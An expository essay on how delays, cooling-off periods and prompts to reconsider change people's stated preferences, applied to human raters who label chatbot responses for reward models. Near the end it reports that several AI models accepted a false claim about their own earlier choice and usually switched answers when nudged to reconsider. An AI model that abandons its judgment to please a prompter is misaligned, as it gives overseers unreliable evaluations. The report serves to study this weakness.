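If people have to build a preference when asked for it, time should matter most for things they have never considered. MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop (2006), in *Contingent Valuation*, compared an unfamiliar good, the reintroduction of red kites (a bird of prey), with a familiar one, electricity from wind power. The average amount that people would pay changed significantly between the first and last rounds of valuation for the kites, but not for wind power. Time to think, information and group discussion all contributed to the change for the kites.

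MacMillan and colleagues conclude that a single interview is good enough for things people already know. For unfamiliar things, they think a survey should work as a "preference engine" that helps people form a value rather than just recording it. Slovic similarly advises survey designers to work as architects. However, red kites and wind power differ in many ways besides familiarity, and an average can stay the same while individual answers move in both directions.

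The experiments by Imas and colleagues also suggest that familiarity doesn't guarantee stable answers. Their online workers were used to deciding whether to do a job now or later, and their Congolese shoppers ate cassava most days, but an imposed wait changed what both groups chose. The particular trade-off may have been unfamiliar, since few people have owned a coupon that grows by a bag of flour a day. Similarly, Ruth may know a lot about deposits but never have had to weigh sympathy against a list of steps.

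### Other explanations for the change

In the four vaccine surveys, 69% of people who had the night to think discussed the decision with their husband or wife, so their later answers might express what the couple wanted. But when Cook and colleagues left out everyone who had talked to someone, demand still fell, usually by more. People who had talked seemed to want slightly more vaccines than those who had not. This comparison is not conclusive, because people decided for themselves whether to talk. The laboratory experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which nobody could talk, is stronger evidence that a wait can change choices without conversation.

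New information does not seem to explain much either. Only four of the 200 people in Hue who waited overnight used any information beyond what the interviewer had given them, and the laboratory participants had no phones. New information is a more serious concern with longer waits. Xianchi Dai and Ayelet Fishbach found in 2013 that people chose more patiently when they learned of a choice a month ahead, but Imas and colleagues point out that a lot can happen in a month.

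Fatigue could account for some of the contradictions in Hue, where people who answered at once worked through six cards at the end of an interview. It is a poor explanation for the lower offers in Kolkata, because the main question there was a single yes or no. In the experiment with the tables of zeros, the delay-control group had the same hour's rest as the group that waited and did not choose any differently.

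The possibility that people wanted to seem prudent is harder to rule out. Interviewers in Kolkata showed everyone a card that reminded them of their income, their risk of disease and the other treatments available. They left the card only with the people who had the night to decide, and encouraged them to think about what the vaccine was worth to them. Someone who has had a day to consider her budget may feel that an enthusiastic yes would look careless, while someone who answers at once may say yes to please the interviewer. In Rodelio Subade's survey about a coral reef in the Philippines, people who were left a questionnaire to be collected later offered about half as much as people who answered in an interview. They had more time, but they also had no interviewer in front of them, so politeness may explain part of the difference.

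Imas and colleagues offered workers a choice that helps test whether waiting made them try to look industrious. They could do 40 tables early or only 35 late, and anyone trying to make that impression would choose the 40. In the online experiment, 56% of those who chose at once picked the 40 tables, compared with about 43% of those who waited. In the laboratory, the figures were 76% and 66%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both suggest that waiting led people to choose less work rather than to try to look industrious.

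Across the four vaccine surveys, people who had the night to think spent an average of 37 minutes on the question. Cook and colleagues did not find that those who thought longer offered less, though this might be expected if thinking lowered their offers. Thinking time is a weak guide to the effect of thinking because, as with response times, those who took longest may have found the decision hardest.

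### Whether the later answer is nearer the truth, and whether it lasts

Economists have mostly welcomed the lower offers, because people tend to promise more than they pay. *An examination of the disparity between hypothetical and actual willingness to pay* reports that the amounts people in Wales said they would give to protect red kites were three times what donors actually gave. If a night's thought lowers an exaggerated offer by a third, the new offer is presumably closer to what the person would pay. But the researchers who ran the four vaccine surveys did not sell anyone a vaccine, so they could not check this.

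Tilley, Logar and Günther (2017), in *The effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment*, compared stated preferences with actual behaviour in a South African programme that paid people to use a toilet and bring their urine to a collection point. Before the programme ran, they asked people what payment they would accept, and gave some of them 24 hours to consider. Both groups named payments far below what it took to get people to take part, and the group that had time to think was further off.

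This result counts against the view that extra time brings out what people really want. When people said what they would pay, time to think lowered a figure that was probably too high. In South Africa, people said what they would accept, and those who had time to think gave a figure that was even more clearly too low. A day's reflection may lead people to name smaller sums of money, whether the accurate figure is higher or lower. A wish to appear reasonable would produce the same pattern. One study can't establish this, and carrying urine to a collection point may be unusually hard to imagine in advance, but the result does mean that we can't assume a lower answer is more accurate.

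There is even less evidence on whether the later answers last. Imas and colleagues, Svedsater and the vaccine researchers did not question people again weeks later to see whether those who had waited gave more consistent answers than those who had not. Other surveys have repeated their questions, but did not compare people who had waited with people who had not. In one, 80% of Bangladeshi respondents said six months later that they would give the same answer to a question about flood protection. *Inter-rater and test-retest reliability of three contingent valuation question formats*, a Nigerian study of bed nets, found correlations of only 0.41 to 0.56 between people's first and second offers.

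People can also change their answers after they have had a chance to think. In a study by Macmillan and colleagues (2002), people discussed wild goose conservation in a group and then said how much they would pay for it. When they met again a week later, more than a third had changed their answers. A researcher who stopped after the first meeting might have mistaken the first answers for considered preferences.

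Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait has to be and whether its effect wears off with repeated use. Both questions matter for raters, who judge many pairs in a day and could not wait an hour before each one. Waiting a few seconds may not produce a smaller version of the effect of waiting an hour. The online workers became more patient after an hour's wait, but the students in the experiments by Chen and colleagues chose the later payment less often after a ten-second wait than when they chose at their own speed.

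## Cooling-off in disputes, purchases and gun sales

Lawmakers and negotiators usually impose delays where anger or a pushy salesman might lead someone into a choice she would regret, whereas nobody had provoked the people who waited to divide up work or to name a price for a vaccine. Some cooling-off periods are delays, such as a five-day wait to collect a handgun, and others are rights to withdraw, such as three days to cancel a contract for a new kitchen. A delay applies to everyone, but a right to withdraw makes a difference only if buyers use it or if sellers behave better because buyers might.

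### Ten minutes after an unfair offer

Economists often study anger with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as €10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but most people reject an offer of €1 or €2.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play this game once and fill in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. In one condition, responders answered the offer before filling in the questionnaire. In the other, they saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire and then answered.

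Responders accepted none of the €1 offers without the delay and 66% with it. For €2 offers, they accepted 16% without the delay and 75% with it. The delay made no significant difference to acceptance of more generous offers. Each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In the experiments by Imas and colleagues, people seemed to use the wait to think about their options. The Maastricht students had less chance to do that, because they were busy answering questions about their favourite colour or social justice, or solving puzzles like those in intelligence tests. The choice of questionnaire made no detectable difference. This suggests that the delay worked mainly by letting anger fade, though Grimm and Mengel did not measure anger.

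It is less clear that the later answer is better. Rawls's standard would exclude a rejection made in anger. But a responder may reject €2 because she thinks nobody should profit from such a split, and still think so when calm. Grimm and Mengel ask why, if the delayed decisions reveal people's true preferences, people under no time pressure choose differently at first. They did not ask which answer the students would stand by.

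### A day to reconsider the offer

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tried a much longer delay with 1,250 people online. Proposers could offer responders either five or two of ten units. Responders accepted or rejected the offer, and only then learned that they could change their answer. The experimenters emailed them 24 hours later to ask for their final decision. Each unit was worth one euro in cash for some pairs, and for others was a lottery ticket worth one euro on average, with a small chance of winning €500.

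| Responders offered two units of ten | Cash | Lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responders | 94 | 112 |
| Rejected at first | 40 (43%) | 31 (28%) |
| Rejected a day later | 37 (39%) | 23 (21%) |
| Switched from rejecting to accepting | 9 | 11 |
| Switched from accepting to rejecting | 6 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high, as the lottery players presumably did. The evidence is fairly weak. The fall in rejections among lottery players is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The difference between the two groups' patterns of switching could also easily be due to chance.

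People playing for cash changed their minds slightly more often than lottery players (16% vs. 12.5%), but their rejection rate hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be random variation in people's choices, and there was no comparison group that answered twice without a day in between.

A day's delay had a much smaller effect here than ten minutes had in Maastricht. One likely reason is that the online responders were asked after the delay to review an answer they had already given, whereas Grimm and Mengel's students had given no earlier answer. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to contradict themselves, which would make the effect of cooling off look smaller than it is.

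Anger may also have lasted. When Oechssler and colleagues asked responders how they had felt while making the final decision, those with the unequal offer recalled more anger than those with the equal one. They recalled about as much anger when playing for cash as when playing for lottery tickets. Nine of the 11 lottery players who switched to accepting said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. They may have been just as annoyed as the others but more interested in the prize.

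Very short delays can have the opposite effect. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) made responders wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before answering. With longer waits, people rejected more of the mildly unfair offers, which gave them 40% of the money. People may notice within a few seconds that an offer is unfair but need longer to get over it. A designer who disables Ruth's submit button for ten seconds can't assume that she will be calmer when it works again.

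### Waiting periods for handguns

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compares every change in US states' handgun waiting periods between 1970 and 2014 with the number of gun deaths. The waits typically last two to seven days.

States with and without waiting periods differ in many other ways, so comparing their death rates directly would be misleading. Luca and colleagues instead compared changes in the rates over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose gun homicides fall from 6.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 adults in a state that introduces a wait, and from 5.0 to 4.5 in states that don't. The other states' rate fell by 10%, so without the law we would expect the first state's rate to have fallen to 5.4. The actual rate of 4.5 is 17% lower than that.

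With many states and years, the same comparison becomes an equation:

log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × wait + γ × background check + other factors

The state effect covers lasting differences between states, and the year effect covers changes that affect all states alike. "Wait" is 1 if the state has a waiting period that year and 0 otherwise. The other factors include poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. A β of about −0.19 corresponds to 17% fewer deaths.

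Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state. They found no significant change in homicides by other means, so people do not seem to have switched to other weapons.

A state might introduce a waiting period just as its murder rate is about to fall for other reasons, such as changes in policing. To address this, Luca and colleagues also examined the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed new waiting periods on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. These states had not chosen when to act. The law also required background checks, so the equation has a separate term for them. The estimate was again 17%. The agreement between the two estimates is good evidence that the waits prevented homicides, though some unmeasured change could still have affected the 19 states differently from the rest.

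The results for suicide are less certain. In the main estimates, gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, but this result did not hold up when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some of their models also suggested that people partly switched to other methods.

We can't infer any buyer's preferences from a drop in deaths. A buyer may have calmed down and no longer wanted to hurt anyone, or he may have wanted to just as much after five days but no longer had the opportunity. Luca and colleagues mention both possibilities, and a third, that a wait may discourage people with a temporary motive from trying to buy a gun at all. State death rates look the same in each case. They also don't measure the preferences of the great majority of buyers, who never shoot anyone and may want the gun as much after the wait as before.

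For homicide, this hardly affects the case for the law, because the main reason to prevent a killing is to protect the victim, whatever the buyer wants. The buyer's considered preference matters more for suicide, where the evidence is weaker. A developer who delays Ruth's labels has no victim to protect, so the delay has to be justified by its effect on the labels.

### Why few buyers cancel

US lawmakers gave consumers the right to cancel certain purchases largely because of door-to-door salesmen, who could wear people down in their own homes. Since the 1970s, a federal rule has given buyers three days to cancel most such sales. Similar rights cover many home improvement contracts and, in some states, gym memberships.

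*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014) describes a 2010 survey in which sellers reported that buyers rarely use these rights. Researchers called 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said nobody ever cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% of customers did. The sellers who agreed to talk may have been more scrupulous than those who refused, and some may have forgotten or played down cancellations. But in a 1981 survey of consumers, none of the buyers had used the federal right to cancel.

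Most buyers may have had no reason to cancel, since 78% of those in the 1981 survey were very satisfied with what they had bought. However, 82% did not receive their purchase until after the three-day cooling-off period, so they had little new information about it while they could still cancel.

Some buyers may not know about the right to cancel. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. This was not an experiment, so the two groups of sellers may differ in other ways. Still, buyers could plausibly overlook a clause in a contract, or feel that cancelling is more acceptable after hearing the seller mention it.

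Even buyers who know about the right may not use it. Sovern suggests several reasons from psychology:

- People become attached to what they own. In one experiment, about nine in ten people refused to swap a mug they had just received for a chocolate bar, and about as many refused to swap the bar for the mug. Another experiment found that holding a restaurant coupon was enough to make people like that restaurant more, so a buyer may grow attached to a kitchen that the contractor has not yet built.
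- Doing nothing is easier than cancelling. A buyer has to remember the deadline and contact the seller, and she may overestimate how likely she is to get round to it.
- Once people have chosen, they tend to defend the choice. They grow more confident in it and discount evidence that it was a mistake. Racegoers in one study rated a horse more highly after predicting that it would win.

Sovern points out that these explanations can't be complete, because people who wouldn't cancel under any circumstances would not respond to a spoken reminder. The way a seller asks also seems to matter. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that customers offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

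A right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers might be offering better deals so that customers don't want to back out. In the earlier article, however, he doubted that such rare cancellations would deter a dishonest seller. The number of cancellations can't show whether the right changes how sellers behave, or how many buyers would make the same choice again.

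### Do outsiders trust a delayed choice more?

Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested whether people think someone who has slept on a decision has a stronger claim to be left alone. The 2,702 US survey respondents read about a player who could open any number of 25 boxes. Each box held $20, but one, chosen at random, held a "curveball" that would wipe out all the player's winnings. Respondents could limit how many boxes the player opened, and knew that their limit might apply to a real player.

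A player who opens n boxes wins 20n × (25 − n)/25 dollars on average. This is highest, at $124.80, for 12 or 13 boxes, and a player who opens all 25 always wins nothing. On average, respondents thought the player should open 9.6 boxes.

Grossmann told one group of respondents that the player would decide at once, a second that the player would learn the rules and decide a day later, and a third that the player would decide at once but could change the decision the next day. The average limits were 17.4, 17.7 and 17.3 boxes, respectively. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about one box, so it seems that respondents gave the player little or no extra freedom when the player had an extra day.

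Respondents did expect a day's wait to affect the player's choice. They predicted that an average player would open 12.2 boxes when deciding at once, 11.1 after waiting a day and 10.9 with a chance to revise. These predictions moved closer to what respondents thought best, but respondents did not loosen their limits. Of the respondents who could also choose whether to make the player wait, 39% did so, and their limits were about as strict as the others'.

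Grossmann suggests that respondents saw the wait as a way to correct moderate mistakes and the limit as a way to stop extreme ones. About a third of respondents set no limit whether or not the player had to wait, so a lack of respect for the player can't be the whole explanation. But the result counts against assuming that other people will treat a choice as more authoritative just because the person waited. A developer deciding whether to override Ruth's label is in a similar position, and would need some evidence that the wait improved the label.

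### Mild emotions and nothing to buy

Ruth is judging advice to a stranger, and neither response takes money from her. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, delay made little difference when the offer was reasonable, so there is no reason to expect a cooling-off period to change most of her labels. It might change more of them if a message were abusive, a response mocked her politics, or her own landlord had kept her deposit that morning. However, none of these experiments tested raters.

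The developer may not want Ruth to calm down first, even when she is angry. If response A is condescending, the tenant will probably be annoyed as soon as he reads it. Ruth's irritation is then useful evidence about the response, and she may have forgotten that irritation by the next morning. Anger at her own landlord is a better reason to wait, because it has nothing to do with how well either response would help the tenant.

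A right to withdraw labels until midnight would also work differently from a right to cancel a kitchen order. Ruth has not bought response A, so she has less reason to feel attached to it, and there is no salesman to offend. But she may still defend her first choice or not bother to go back, especially if she is paid by the item and not for rechecking. If she withdraws nothing, the developer can't conclude that she stands by all of her labels.

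A rater who knows that she can withdraw might even give more careless first answers. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought that customers were more willing to buy because they could cancel. Oechssler and colleagues avoided this problem by not mentioning the second decision until people had made the first, but raters would soon learn to expect a second decision.

Asking Ruth directly would probably produce more changes than leaving her to withdraw labels herself. When Oechssler and colleagues emailed responders to ask for a final decision, 93% of those with the unequal offer gave one, and 14% of the whole group changed their answer. Few of Sovern's sellers reported cancellation rates nearly that high. The comparison is rough, because cancelling a building contract takes much more effort than the one click needed to change an answer in a game.

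## Experiments that ask people to reconsider

In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical gambles like those that had led Savage to break the rule that an outcome common to both options should not affect the choice between them. They then showed the participants arguments about their choices and let them choose again. Unlike Savage, most of those who had broken the rule still broke it after reading the case for it.

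The study was small and no money was at stake, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger recent experiments with the same result. In one, an argument against the rule persuaded some people who had followed it to start breaking it. People who keep their answers may be rejecting the rule, or they may not have understood how it applies to their choices. Slovic and Tversky discussed the rule only as it applied to particular gambles and did not first ask whether people wanted to follow it in general, so their result fits either explanation.

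### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted to follow before giving them a chance to break any. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw the rules, each shown as a pattern of coloured circles in which a colour could stand for any lottery paying between $0 and $30. Under one rule, if a participant chose blue over green and green over red, the experimenters would choose blue over red for her. She had to wait 30 seconds before either accepting the rule or keeping the choice for herself. Her decision could affect her pay, so she had a reason to accept only rules she trusted for any lotteries in that range.

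Participants then made choices in 33 lottery problems, which Nielsen and Rehbeck chose because people often break the rules in such problems. In the last part, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, with an explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict in place. Any of their original or revised decisions could determine their pay.

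Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each rule, but those who accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' lottery choices conflicted with rules they had accepted in 468 cases. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%. In the rest, they changed something but did not resolve the conflict in either of these ways. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that when people break these rules, they are often making a mistake by their own standards.

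The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time. In another version of the experiment, turning down a rule cost $1, so people accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. Some people probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired, not because they stood by both answers. Ruth might leave her twentieth review prompt of the day unresolved for the same reason.

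Some evidence also suggests that people valued the chance to revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants whether they would rather have $1 or have their revised choices count, and just under half gave up the dollar for at least one rule.

### Decoy rules

Participants might have changed their choices because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. To detect this, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule as a decoy. Under the decoy for the example above, someone who preferred blue to green and green to red would choose red over blue. A person who goes along with whatever is on the screen should accept the decoys too, and then change her choices to fit them.

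On average, only 11% of people accepted a given decoy. In the 124 conflicts that followed, they changed their lottery choices to fit the decoy in 20% and dropped the decoy in 35%. If 20% is a fair measure of compliance and confusion, these would account for less than half of the 47% who changed their choices to fit a sensible rule.

People who accept an absurd rule may be unusually compliant or may not have been paying attention. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore looked separately at people who had accepted both a rule and its decoy. These people changed their choices in 40% of their conflicts with the rule and 19% of their conflicts with the decoy, so differences between people do not fully explain the gap.

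The averages hide large differences between rules, however.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Give the same answer when the same pair comes up again | 79% of 52 conflicts | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
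| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both should not change your choice | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options should not change your choice | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better odds of beating any given amount | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these data, accounting for some participants contributing many more conflicts than others. The difference between rule and decoy then remained only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For the other four rules, the evidence is too weak to distinguish sincere correction from compliance, though in some cases this is because so few people accepted the decoy.

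Consistency is the rule that matters most for raters, because self-agreement measures it. When participants saw that they had answered the same question differently, they made the answers match in 41 of 52 cases, and they never simply dropped the rule. But a person can restore consistency by changing either answer. If Ruth learns that she picked A on Monday and B on Thursday, she may want to be consistent and still have no strong view about which answer was right.

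Slovic and Tversky's participants declined to follow the independence rule, and an example shows why people might resist it. Most people would take a certain $10 over an 80% chance of $13.50. Under independence, they should then also take a 25% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $13.50, because the second pair is just the first with a 75% chance of winning nothing mixed into both options. But this also removes the certainty, which may have been the main attraction of the $10. On Nielsen and Rehbeck's version of this problem, 37 people accepted the rule and broke it. Of these, 21 left the conflict as it was and 11 changed their choices to follow the rule.

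Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again with 500 people online. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the decoy in 31% as well. Those who changed their choices to fit the rule took 28 seconds on average to make their first click, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group might have had a stronger preference for the rule. But they may have been faster because they were just going along with the screen, and the identical result for the decoy makes that explanation at least as likely. People who did badly on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule, while those who did well were about equally likely to do either.

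Bayle and colleagues ran an online experiment with 451 Americans that tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had broken the rule corrected, on average, 21% of their conflicts with it, compared with 7% for the decoy. The figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. The effect is real, but it was much smaller among online workers, who are probably more like raters than students are. Of the online participants, 51% had also accepted the decoy, which suggests that many did not understand what they were accepting.

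### Does pointing out a conflict tell people what to change?

Even without a decoy, telling people that two of their answers conflict suggests that something needs fixing. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to measure the size of this effect by surveying 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments. Students chose between safer and riskier plans, and made the same choice again in a different format. For example, one format might show two stages of chance and the other only the final odds. The researchers then showed students their two answers side by side, asked whether it made sense for the answers to be the same or different, and let students change one, both or neither.

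About half the time, the two answers a student saw already agreed. These placebo cases show how often people change an answer just because someone asked. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the revision rate was 46.0% when the answers conflicted and 1.9% when they agreed.

That large difference rules out people just clicking around or answering afresh with the usual choice noise. It doesn't rule out compliance, because a student who wanted to please the researchers would have had nothing to fix in the placebo cases. Decoys are a better test of compliance because they create a conflict that a thoughtful person would resolve by dropping the rule.

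Another of Benjamin and colleagues' results does count against compliance. Over the two sessions, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. But inconsistencies did not fall at all for one rule, which is roughly that things that might have happened, but did not, should make no difference to what a person chooses now. The students faced the same kind of prompt for this rule as for the others, so a general wish to please the researchers should have reduced these inconsistencies too.

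A researcher can also avoid the hint by letting people revise their choices without mentioning any rule or conflict. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) review several such experiments in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and report that reconsidering tended to make people more consistent there too. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that this approach makes it less clear why the later choice should count for more than the earlier one. The participant has chosen again without learning anything about how her answers fit together.

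These controls suggest that compliance explains some but not all revisions. It probably explains more when the rule is hard to understand and the participant is working online for a small payment.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the variance of the errors in students' choices fell by 70%. They found no systematic change in average willingness to take risks, though this second estimate was imprecise. We would expect both results if reconsidering mainly reduces choice noise. However, the researchers took the last measurements just after a second round of prompts, so the low final rates of inconsistency don't show how consistent the students would have been a month later with nobody pointing out their conflicting choices.

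### Rules that people break on purpose

Herweg and colleagues thought Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the rules. Sensible rules may look better next to absurd decoys, and only people who had accepted a rule could say they had meant to break it. In their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, they left out the decoys and called the rules "choice assistants". They also showed every student all her choices relevant to a rule, whether or not she had broken it.

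The researchers chose lotteries that might give a person a reason to break the rules. In one problem, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but the first gave a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first therefore had better odds. But one random number decided the outcome of both, and for a fifth of the numbers the first lottery paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreaded the regret of missing that €30 might prefer the second. In two such problems, 52% of the 237 students in the main part of the study took the lottery with worse odds at least once. None of the 112 other students who saw a list of the odds without the matching numbers did so.

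Herweg and colleagues counted a broken rule as a mistake if the student ended up wanting the rule and changed her choices to fit it. They counted it as intentional if she ended up not wanting the rule and her choices still broke it. Of about 240 cases that clearly fit either definition, 70% were intentional. The share was lowest for dominance, at 45%, and highest for branch independence, at 91%.

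Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had accepted a rule at the start, which makes broken rules look more like mistakes. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own sample of students in the same way, the share of violations that were intentional fell to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for consistency and 63% for branch independence.

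But "intentional" is a strong word for some of these cases. In about seven in ten of them, the student had turned the rule down at the start and never changed her mind, so she could have ended up in this group by doing nothing. Students also had to click a button before they could change anything. In the part of the study that listed only the odds, students saw the same pair of lotteries twice as a test of consistency. About a quarter of students gave different answers at least once, and by Herweg and colleagues' method, 71% of the clear cases count as intentional. A few of these students may have wanted to spread their bets, but most of them probably saw little difference between the lotteries or didn't think it worth the trouble to change anything.

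The studies do agree on some points. In Bonn, too, students broke a rule about as often whether they had accepted it (41%) or not (39%). In each study, people were also more likely to leave some kinds of conflict unresolved than others. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, they most often changed their choices to fit consistency, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Across the studies, people were less willing to change their choices when a rule required them to ignore something they might care about, such as a certainty they were giving up or a prize they could have won.

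Bayle and colleagues explain part of this pattern differently, suggesting that people fail to apply rules that are complicated. Dominance seems to be an example. More people accepted it than any other rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and hardly anyone would defend taking worse odds for no reason, yet people left half of their conflicts with it unresolved. They may not have seen why their choices broke it. Unless a rater understands what is wrong with her earlier answers, then, a review prompt can't reveal what she would stand by.

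### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Slovic and Tversky supplied the arguments, but rating projects often ask raters to write their own reasons. Some psychologists have found that writing reasons can change people's preferences for the worse, though it might encourage care.

In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Expert rankings are a doubtful standard for judging other people's preferences. An experiment that Wilson and colleagues published in 1993 used a better one, students' later satisfaction with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and some first had to write down their reasons for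 liking or disliking each one. Those who wrote reasons picked a humorous poster over an art print more often, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

Wilson's explanation is that people write down whatever is easy to put into words and then choose the option that those words favour. It is easier to say what is funny about a poster than what is beautiful about a painting. Ruth could have the same problem with the tenant's question. She can easily write that response B "gives four clear steps", but may find it hard to describe why A would comfort the tenant. If she has to justify every label, she may choose B when she otherwise would not have.

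The replication record suggests that giving reasons harms some kinds of judgment, but not choices in general. In 2000 McMackin and Slovic found that it worsened people's judgments of advertisements, a harm similar to that in the jam and poster experiments, but improved their answers to questions of fact. Their study used different materials, so it extends the idea but does not directly replicate either experiment. The poster result in particular deserves some caution because it came from a small sample and relied on how satisfied people said they were.

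The reasons people give may also have little to do with why they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people to pick the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. A rater who always picks the response on the left could presumably still write sensible reasons for each choice.

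### Defending a response one had rejected

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of your choice. In the original 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people picked the face they found more attractive from two photographs. The experimenters sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these cases.

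Wu tested the same thing with 50 online raters. Each rater read 20 pairs of chatbot responses and clicked the better one in each. For half of the pairs, the next page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of these pairs, the response shown was the one the rater had rejected. Raters objected to 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected.

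One rater chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star and mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu then used AI models to sort the justifications by which response they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the rater wrote | Number of switches |
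|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 71 (35.5%) |

The raters may still have had preferences despite these figures. In more than a third of cases, they described what they liked about the response they had clicked, although a different one was in front of them. They seem to have remembered their reasons and not checked the page. Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected response on its own merits. Nine raters who had not objected to any switch described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed and kept quiet. The raters also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, which suggests that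 many choices were close. A switch between two responses that seem equally good is easy to miss and does little harm.

Using AI judges would not remove the problem. Wu also told 15 AI models, released in 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Wu then stated the models' choices correctly but added that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The typical model complied 91% of the time. A review prompt that hints at the desired answer can therefore produce nearly complete compliance, at least from these models.

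### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu next examined how much damage unnoticed wrong labels would do. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a set of about 160,000 pairs and trained reward models on the results.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if response A's score is 2 higher than response B's, raters pick A 88% of the time. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 80%, and the model learns a gap of about 1.4. With 30% reversed, A's share is 65% and the gap is about 0.6. A still ranks above B, so a test that only checks which response scores higher will detect little until nearly half of the labels are wrong.

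Wu's results followed this pattern. In the smaller of two reward models, reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected responses. But reversing 10% lowered that model's accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking gap. In the larger model, the average gap did not halve until 33% of the labels were reversed.

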